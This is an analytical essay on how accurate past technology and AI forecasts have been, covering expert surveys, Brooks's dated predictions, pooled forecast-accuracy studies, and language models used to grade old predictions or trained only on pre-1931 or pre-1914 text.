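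*Superforecasters* are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, while the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold standard that July. The Brier scores for this one question are

$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84,$$

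so the specialists did a little better, but both did far worse than someone who had said 50%. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for expecting sudden progress, had put the chance at only 16% or a little more.

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The median date at which surveyed researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task then moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, according to Sarma and colleagues. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. It is hard to see why machines that were better at every task would need another 69 years to take over the work, so the wording of a question evidently affects the answers as much as the respondent's view of AI does.

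Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 forecasts with the results, lists several milestones that were late as well as some that came early. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but neither had happened when the essay appeared in 2023.

The forecasting site Metaculus provides a larger sample. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. He cites an earlier review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. The forecasts that expected progress much too late seem to be concentrated in mathematics, code and language.

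### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found at least as many breast cancers while doing 44% less scan reading. But mammograms are only one kind of image, and no program had replaced radiologists across all kinds by 2021. He was plainly wrong about AI's effects. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and still complained of shortages.

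A rough calculation shows why the effect didn't follow. Researchers who timed radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. The rest went on things like supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all of the interpreting, each radiologist could handle

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.36} \approx 1.6$$

times as many cases. That is a large gain, but hospitals could absorb it by ordering 60% more scans, and they do order more when scans become quicker and cheaper. As with the telephone, knowing what the machine could do was not enough to predict what people would do with it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he was right about the direction.

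### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, regularly checks his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions with dates attached, covering self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most said "no earlier than" a given year.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that Brooks's 2018 predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

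Brooks's best AI prediction was that the field would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key idea. Language models became that next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks was right about the timing, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, he still thought it might be a quite different approach.

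Six months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks gave early verdicts on seven predictions dated from 2026 to 2028. He marked the six NET predictions correct because none of the predicted events had happened or was about to happen. The seventh, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, failed.

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction comes true whenever progress is slow, so it should be compared with what others predicted at the time. In 2018, carmakers and technology companies were promising driverless taxis within a few years. Brooks did well by comparison. He predicted that such taxis would not serve ten big American cities before 2025, and the leading company, Waymo, served five that year.

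His grades should be read with some care, however. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but in his view have not, such as taxis that ask a remote human for help. He relaxed that standard for one of the predictions he settled early, which made it harder for him to be right. He was stricter in January 2026, when he said that a conversational program with long-term memory still did not exist, because language models need a separate mechanism to remember earlier conversations. ChatGPT had been drawing on users' past chats for months by then, and many of those users would have said that such a program did exist.

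The list also contains almost nothing about mathematics, programming or writing, where AI moved fastest. Most of its correct predictions are about machines that have to work in streets and homes. Brooks reported in 2026 that he had still seen no convincing demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. His record is good evidence that robots are slow to arrive, but little evidence of how quickly AI will learn to do work on a computer.

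### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018, 33 were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly correct predictions get half credit.

The two figures used to be closer: the writers scored the 2025 predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses, which gave a strict score of 20% and a generous one of 45%. They grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. They also argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline, since most of the predictions name an unusual event, such as a particular takeover collapsing. That is fair, but without a probability for each prediction, nobody can say how much better than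 chance 48% is.

An analysis by topic, which covers the predictions made up to 2024, gives half credit for partials:

| Topic | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

Wise found that Americans before 1940 predicted inventions more accurately than the effects of those inventions. This table fits that finding only loosely, because predictions about adoption were the most accurate. When a topic has four predictions, changing one verdict can move its score by 25 percentage points.

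Many of the predictions marked wrong came true after their deadlines. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would openly become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than a billion dollars training one model, which also happened after the deadline. The score therefore understates how useful these predictions were to a reader who wanted to know what was coming, though not to an investor who needed the date.

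### The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026

The most closely watched current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small American research group. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because superhuman AI could arrive long after 2027 but not long before it.

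Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then assessed the story's accuracy in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Meanwhile, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

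Less than three months later they made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

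Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. One way to reach that number is to apply the 80% to the exponent:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7.$$

METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which the same arithmetic converts to a range of 1.2 to 2.4. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

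The forecasters acknowledge that their model was probably wrong, although events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. They checked the new date in several simpler ways. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, while the same approach gave late 2027 for the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated and mid-2028 for employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods are not independent, since several use information from the same company, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

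The forecast has a definite date, so it will be easy to check at the end of 2027. But if the whole industry heeds the warning and pauses, as the forecasters want, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

### Can long-run history predict AI?

Some forecasters appeal to a much longer record than the last two years. Kurzweil, for instance, extends his curve of accelerating change back to the Big Bang. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) object to using history this way. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are largely about how history works, and that technical knowledge can't settle them.

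The American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He proposed a law of acceleration based on this and later applied it to human thought, which he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Neither coal production nor human thought followed this law.

The critics of such curves have had similar trouble. Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, believes that growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at some ceiling $K$:

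$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}.$$

While $y$ is far below $K$, this is almost identical to exponential growth, so early data can't show where the ceiling is or whether there is one. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to Internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has to defend three claims: that a machine can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, but it works less well against the AI Futures Project, whose forecast needs recent trends to last for only about another year.

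Some of the sceptical evidence they cite has also become outdated quickly. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 argument that AI which learns from people will not outperform them, which is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Their evidence on research is more durable. They cite a 2020 study by economists which found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, because new ideas get harder to find. To keep up the same pace of discovery, research effort would then have to grow by

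$$2^{1/13} - 1 \approx 5.5\%$$

a year. AI could add effort much faster than that if it can do the work of researchers. It would help less if progress is waiting for something AI can't speed up, such as a slow experiment or a new factory, and the history of coal or the Internet can't tell a forecaster which of these will hold.

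## Studies that pool hundreds of forecasts

One forecaster, book or survey can do well or badly for reasons that don't apply to others. A few research teams have therefore gathered forecasts from many documents, with each team grading its whole collection by a single rule. The forecasts' success rates range from 14% to 89% across these studies, partly because the teams chose different rules.

### A 30% margin of error

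In 2011 an American analysis company working for the US Defense Department graded about 300 technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Each forecast predicted the year of an event, and the team counted it as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

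*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did. These figures understate the drop in accuracy, because longer forecasts could miss by more and still count as successes. A five-year forecast could be off by a year and a half, and a 20-year forecast by six years.

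Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative data were the most accurate. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, as Albright's judges had found for computing, but Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data.

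The study is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that look more than 20 years ahead, because the team treated them as outliers and removed them. The 14% therefore mostly describes forecasts that look 11 to 20 years ahead.

### Sixteen documents from 1964 to 2000

Muehlhauser hired the same team to study longer-range forecasts because it had documented its methods unusually well. The resulting paper was *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents with forecasts at least ten years ahead, including the RAND Delphi study, *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. One contained only other people's forecasts, so the team used the other 16. It extracted 769 forecasts from them and managed to verify 435, usually from at least two sources.

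By the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The rate was 41% for population, 37% for technology (47 of 128) and 19% for the economy. The successes listed by field add up to only 147, so the report contains some small errors. For the statistical tests, Mullins removed the 12 forecasts with the largest errors, which left 423. All 12 had failed, but removing them raised the overall rate by only one percentage point.

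The 30% rule counts an event that came too early as a failure, which produces strange results when a forecaster predicted something that already existed, or seemed to. In 1964, RAND's experts predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The team noticed that the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Because that was 42 years before the predicted date, the rule counts the forecast as a failure, though the experts probably had some better weapon in mind.

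Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. But the team could measure an error in years only for the 236 events that had happened, so this comparison excluded the other 187 forecasts, 44% of the total. Many of those were presumably too optimistic, like the RAND panel's date for fusion power, so forecasters may still have expected events too early more often than too late.

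### Trends and expert opinion

The study's most quoted result is that extending trends worked better than asking experts. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and economic models | 5 | 109 | 38% |
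| Scenarios and gaming | 4 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 61 | 16% |

Both kinds of trend analysis beat expert opinion by a statistically significant margin. Quantitative trends also beat scenarios, but their lead over models could easily be due to chance.

These tests treat every forecast as independent, but forecasts from one document share authors, assumptions and a date. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND Delphi study of 1964, so their poor record shows that one famous survey did badly, which is a much weaker finding than that experts do badly in general.

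The lead of quantitative trends also depends heavily on one document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the 80 forecasts and 19 of the 38 successes. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends would be

$$\frac{38 - 19}{80 - 28} \approx 37\%,$$

about the same as for models.

The methods were also applied to different questions. An analyst can extend a trend only if somebody has already measured it, as with the population of cities. RAND asked its experts about topics such as controlled fusion, for which there was no series to extend. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same questions. Earlier studies of market and earnings forecasts came closer to this, and Mullins cites several that found quantitative methods more accurate. In one experiment, experts who adjusted quantitative forecasts made them worse. Extending a trend, where one exists, is therefore plausibly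 more accurate than asking experts, but this study adds little evidence for this.

### The uninformed guess

To find out whether a success rate of 35% shows any skill, Mullins estimated how often somebody with no knowledge would succeed. The longest forecast in the sample looked 36 years ahead, and the largest remaining error was 23 years. Mullins added these together and assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a horizon of $t$ years, the 30% rule accepts a window of about $1 + 0.6t$ years. Averaging over all horizons from 1 to 36 years gives the guesser's chance of success:

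$$\frac{1}{36}\sum_{t=1}^{36} \frac{1 + 0.6t}{59} = \frac{12.1}{59} \approx 21\%.$$

Muehlhauser finds the baselines in both this study and the earlier one unconvincing. He doesn't explain why in detail, but he argues in general that a random baseline needs a fixed list of possible answers. If a question asks whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, a random answer has a one in three chance of being right, but there is no such list for a forecast that fusion power will arrive in 1986.

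The arithmetic supports his doubts. The 59-year span comes from the collection of forecasts, not from how soon any event was likely. With a span of 100 years, the guesser would succeed only 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every event will happen within the 59 years, which nobody could have known about fusion or a base on the Moon. It includes horizons of one to nine years, although every forecast in the study looked at least ten years ahead. Starting the average at ten years raises the guesser's success rate from 21% to 25%.

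The statistical test has a separate problem. It could only show that a method was less accurate than guessing. When it didn't show this for any method, Mullins concluded that they were all more accurate. Expert opinion therefore passed with a success rate of 17% after the removal of outliers, below the guesser's 21%. In an appendix that keeps the outliers, the experts' rate is 15%, which is significantly worse than guessing by the same test.

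The guesser's chance of success rises as the accepted window widens, so the baseline also affects how to interpret the study's results across horizons. The success rates were nearly the same at every horizon, and Mullins reported that no time frame was more accurate than another.

| Horizon | Forecasters | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | about 31% |

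If one accepts the baseline, forecasters did almost three times as well as a guesser when predicting ten years ahead, but only slightly better than a guesser beyond twenty years. This drop is closer to the decline in the earlier study than the flat success rates suggest.

A random baseline makes more sense for a small study that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 a group made 18 predictions about mental health care thirty years later, nine that something would happen and nine that it would not. Thirteen (72%) were right. Random guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence of skill, though comparing the predictions with those of a well-informed nurse in 1981 would have been a harder test.

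### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They found five publications with specific technical predictions and a clear date: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an Army project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, leaving out vague ones and any they could not check from published sources.

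Ten Army scientists graded the statements. A technology counted as available if someone in any country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the field best. The average score was 76%.

Other ways of counting the same grades give different results. The rate is 81% if a statement counts as correct when it scored at least half, and 73% if it has to score more than half. It rises to 89% if the forecast only has to name a line of research that has made progress and still attracts funding, a test that fusion power would also pass. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later paper by the same pair for NATO, gives the accuracy as "76% or better",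 depending on the definition.

Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, scored 87%, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which resembles Albright's result for computing. Part of the gap arises because the list includes contradictory forecasts. One is that an aircraft will carry an electromagnetic gun, and another is that no ground or air platform will have one. There is a similar pair about lasers. At least one forecast in each pair was almost bound to fail, but even if each pair produced one success and one failure, removing all four would raise the 65% only to about 67%.

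Some of the forecasts were easy. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and most graders gave it half credit. The V-22 Osprey, a military transport with such rotors, had first flown in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared. There is no baseline for how many of the 81 statements an ordinary officer of the 1990s would have expected to come true.

A more serious weakness, according to Kott and Perconti, is that their study did not count the technologies that the five sources failed to predict. For an army, failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon can be worse than expecting one that never arrives.

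### Why 76% and 37% don't conflict

The 76% for military technology can't be compared directly with the 37% for technology in the Mullins study, because the two studies measured different things. The gap therefore doesn't show that soldiers are twice as good at forecasting as everyone else.

| | Mullins | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| What had to happen | The event, within 30% of the horizon | A tested system, by 2020 |
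| If it came much too early | Failure | Success |
| If it came slightly late | Success | Failure |
| If the forecast was half right | Success or failure only | Partial credit |
| If the forecaster wrote "possible" | Left out | Graded as "will happen" |

Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020. The horizon is 25 years, so under the 30% rule the forecast is correct if the vehicle appears between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If an army tested such a vehicle in 2005, the forecast succeeds under the military rule but fails under the 30% rule. If the first one appeared in 2025, it fails under the military rule but succeeds under the 30% rule.

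Kott and Perconti also judged the military forecasts only by whether a technology worked, while many of the other forecasts were about how widely people would use one. They chose this rule because armies often don't use a new weapon until a war makes it necessary. The rule suits a research manager deciding what to fund, but a manufacturer deciding when to build a factory would care more about the date and the number of buyers.

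Nobody has graded both collections by the same rule, so the difference of 39 percentage points can't show whether either group was better at forecasting.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues avoided several of these problems by writing the questions in advance and putting the same ones to specialists and to other well-educated people. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. The average Brier scores over 5, 10 and 25 years were:

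| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would declare nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still scored about 0.05, compared with 0.12 for somebody who always said there was no chance. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just warning more often. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

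In a later paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers used a measure called the AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Random answers score 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. The researchers attributed these high scores to both unusually good forecasters and easy questions. Most people, for example, could have guessed that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power.

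The specialists' advantage seems to conflict with Wise's finding that expertise in a field did not make Americans' predictions more accurate. But Wise's experts may have attempted harder questions than the non-experts did, while everyone in Tetlock and colleagues' study had the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that people understand the requirements for building a bomb much better than the causes of border changes. If so, expertise should help most with technologies whose requirements engineers already know.

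The nuclear questions were partly about technology, but one that was more than forty years old. Forecasters had to judge which governments would want a bomb, be able to build one and be willing to declare it, which is closer to predicting whether a technology will be adopted than whether it is feasible. The study therefore gives some reason to trust specialists' forecasts of who will acquire a known technology over 25 years, but almost no evidence about whether they can foresee an invention. The researchers warn that they chose slow-changing subjects in a fairly calm period, and that participants spent only about a minute on each country.

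Two other results probably apply more widely. Averaging many people's forecasts beat most of the individuals, and it helped most at 25 years. Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risks add up. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Under this rule, most people who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years gave too low a figure for 25 years. The rule assumes the risk stays constant, which may not be true of a technology that gets cheaper every year.

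### Does past progress predict the next advance?

A trend that predicts the next twenty years well may still predict next year poorly. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested how well trends predict the short term, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They followed 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and counted an advance when that level beat its previous record by more than about 26%.

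They then built two statistical models to estimate the chance of an advance in the coming year. One used four facts about a capability's history, including its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. The other added twenty facts about the products on sale, such as how many there were and how manufacturers were competing. For each test year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted the models only to data from earlier years.

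The extra data made the forecasts worse. The AUC fell by 0.042 on average and was lower in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30–40% chance, the advance followed only 10% of the time.

The simpler model was not much of a success either. Its Brier score was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger one. There were 262 advances in 2,393 cases, or about 10.9%, so somebody who stated that figure every time would have scored

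$$0.109 \times 0.891 \approx 0.097.$$

Nobody could have known the exact figure in advance, but past advances evidently added little to a good estimate of how common advances are.

A model with 24 inputs can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns when it has so few advances to learn from, and some of the earliest versions had only 55 past cases. The records also lacked prices and sales, which might have been more useful than counts of products. The result therefore doesn't rule out that market data could help, and it covers only electronic components one year ahead.

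M'Hamdi and Jeong found one reason the timing is so hard to predict. In 29 capabilities they studied closely, 49 of 63 bursts of rapid progress lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement in the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. Their measure somewhat exaggerates how sudden the progress was, because it records only new highs and some years are missing. But if progress does come in jumps, a forecaster could be right about the average rate over a decade and still have little idea which year the next jump will come.

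## Language models that grade old predictions or know only old texts

Grading old predictions is slow: Arb's project on three science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks. A language model can process a long article in minutes, and its training data covers much of what happened later, so several people have tried using one as the grader. Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, to measure how unlikely those models rate later events.

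### Repeating Arb's grading by machine

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested the idea on one article, Isaac Asimov's forecast of life in 2019 for the Toronto Star. OpenAI's models listed the article's predictions about technology and scored each one in Arb's categories. The number of predictions GPT-4o listed varied from 6 to 17 from run to run, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. A newer model, o1, listed 12 to 17.

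In the run that Spicer reported, the model's list covered 10 of Arb's 14 predictions, or 71%, and the model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did. With so few predictions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted the prompt a few times to bring them closer, so the agreement isn't an independent check. Spicer expected more examples to raise the agreement to about 90%. That would make the model better at copying Arb but not necessarily more accurate, since readers had already persuaded Arb to change some of its verdicts.

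Two of the four missing predictions were about birth rates, and the model had been told to list only technology. The others were a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", which Spicer thought the model had merged with other predictions about space. As with Kurzweil's predictions, merging claims can change the hit rate, since people were living on a space station by 2019 but nobody had gone back to the Moon. Newer models would probably give more consistent lists than GPT-4o did, but there would still be more than one way to divide the text into predictions.

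The savings are also smaller than they look, because collecting the texts took five of Arb's eight person-weeks and Spicer did not try to automate it.

### Hacker News threads from 2015

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried machine grading on a much larger sample in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He sent GPT-5.1 the 30 front-page articles, with their comments, from each day of December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost $58. Using every front page for a month avoided selecting threads because someone in them had turned out to be right.

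Karpathy's prompt instructed the model to use "our benefit of hindsight". He asked for a summary of the thread, an account of what had happened since, awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and letter grades for individual commenters. He then averaged each person's grades.

The prompt required a "most wrong" comment in every thread, even those in which nobody predicted anything. It also did not define a prediction or give a way to decide whether one came true. As a result, at least one A+ in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025) rewarded knowledge of the subject more than foresight. It went to the top commenter, who averaged A− over 25 grades, for having "correctly emphasized multiprocess sandboxing", which means running parts of a browser separately so that a flaw in one does less damage. That was good advice in 2015, but major browsers already worked this way.

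Karpathy read the results for a few hours and found them interesting, but reported no comparison with human graders. One way to check the grades would be a test that a commenter proposed for Kurzweil's predictions, in which graders see either a claim or its opposite. Rerunning all 930 threads with some claims reversed would cost about another $58.

### Archives and a magazine's audit

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, found the same confusion between predictions and remarks about the present. The archive is a public database in which AI tracks and grades tens of thousands of predictions. Alex Tabarrok, an economist, was surprised to be its highest-ranked individual. He advised readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt", because some of the entries seemed to be about events of the time. Such entries can raise a score considerably. If a person's real predictions come true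 half the time, but 20 of every 100 entries are true statements about the present, the hit rate will be

$$\frac{80 \times 0.5 + 20}{100} = 60\%.$$

The archive ranks people by the Wilson score, which is roughly the lowest hit rate that is plausible given their results. Somebody who was right 80 times out of 100 has a Wilson score of about 71% and ranks above somebody who was right 9 times out of 10, whose score is about 60%. Bryan Caplan was more accurate than Tabarrok but ranked lower because he made fewer predictions. The score accounts for luck in small samples but doesn't adjust for how easy the predictions were.

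Grading forecasts before they are due can inflate any archive's hit rate, whether people or machines do the grading, because a forecast that something will happen by a certain year can come true early but usually can't fail until the deadline. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* lists 14,035 forecasts from Hacker News since 2008. By the end of November 2026 its makers had graded 5,807 of them, and 41% had clearly come true. But of the forecasts for 2029, the site lists 162 as true, 7 as false and 3,876 as pending, which is a hit rate of 96% so far. Leaving out everything due in 2026 or later lowers the overall hit rate only to 39%, because the site has many older forecasts, but a newer archive's hit rate could be inflated much more.

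The Economist also used AI to audit the predictions in its leading articles. It cited a 1999 article that said oil could fall to a very low price, shortly before the price rose sharply. *Prediction*, a blog post by the novelist Arnon Grunberg, quotes the magazine's verdict on itself: "When we are moderately out-of-consensus, our record is good." Its more outlandish predictions were more often wrong. Grunberg doubts that this made the moderate ones better.

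His doubt is reasonable, because bolder predictions can fail more often and still show more foresight. Even so, comparing predictions with the consensus of their time is better than only counting how many came true.

### Surprisal and bits per byte

A modern model is poorly suited to judging what that consensus was. Its training data includes the outcomes of nearly every old prediction, so its estimates of how surprising those predictions were could suffer from hindsight bias, as people's do. A model trained only on old text might instead estimate what a well-read person of the time would have expected, a baseline that most studies of old predictions lack.

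To measure this, researchers use a language model, which gives each word (or part of a word) a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability $P$ of the whole text. The text's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of $P$. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a text with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

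Suppose a model has read "They crossed the Atlantic by" and gives "ship" a probability of 1/4 and "rocket" a probability of 1/4,096. The surprisals are

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits} \quad \text{and} \quad -\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4{,}096} = 12 \text{ bits}.$$

Long texts have a higher surprisal than short ones because they contain more words. Researchers therefore divide the surprisal by the text's length in bytes. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. Counting the space before each word, "ship" is five bytes long and "rocket" is seven, so they have 0.4 and about 1.7 bits per byte.

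### Talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a language model trained on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day", calculated Talkie's surprisal for each in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

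Surprisal depends on names and vocabulary as well as on how predictable events were. A sentence about President Eisenhower and a hydrogen bomb contains words that were rare or unknown before 1931, whether or not anyone could have foreseen a powerful new weapon. Once most of the names in the news are unfamiliar, another thirty years may not add much surprisal. This could explain the plateau without any change in how predictable events were. Surprisal alone therefore doesn't show that people in 1930 could have foreseen the 1930s much better than the 1960s, or the 1960s about as well as the 1990s.

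Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt and plan to study how forecasting gets worse over longer periods. They also suggest testing whether such a model could come up with later inventions by itself, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or xerography, the basis of the photocopier, patented in 1942. That would be closer to a test of foresight, because the model would have to produce the idea instead of reacting to a description of it.

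### A model from 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English texts printed between 1700 and 1913. They tested it and several other models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The table gives the average bits per byte for events before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before | Events after |
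|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |

TypewriterLM's increase of 0.37 bits per byte adds up to about 30 bits over an 80-byte text, making the text roughly a billion times less probable. Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training text probably covered nearly all the events, showed no such increase for twentieth-century events. The old models' increase therefore reflects what was missing from their training text.

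But some of the 30 bits probably come from how the test worked. Luo and colleagues scored each description together with the words "This took place in" and the year. Years such as 1964 seldom appear in books printed before 1914. If such a year were a thousand times less likely than a familiar one, that alone would account for about 10 of the 30 bits.

The scores also began to rise shortly before each cutoff, even for events that had already happened and didn't need to be foreseen. By 1913, authors had had little time to write about the events of 1910, and books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's training text. Surprisal therefore depends partly on how much of that text is about a subject.

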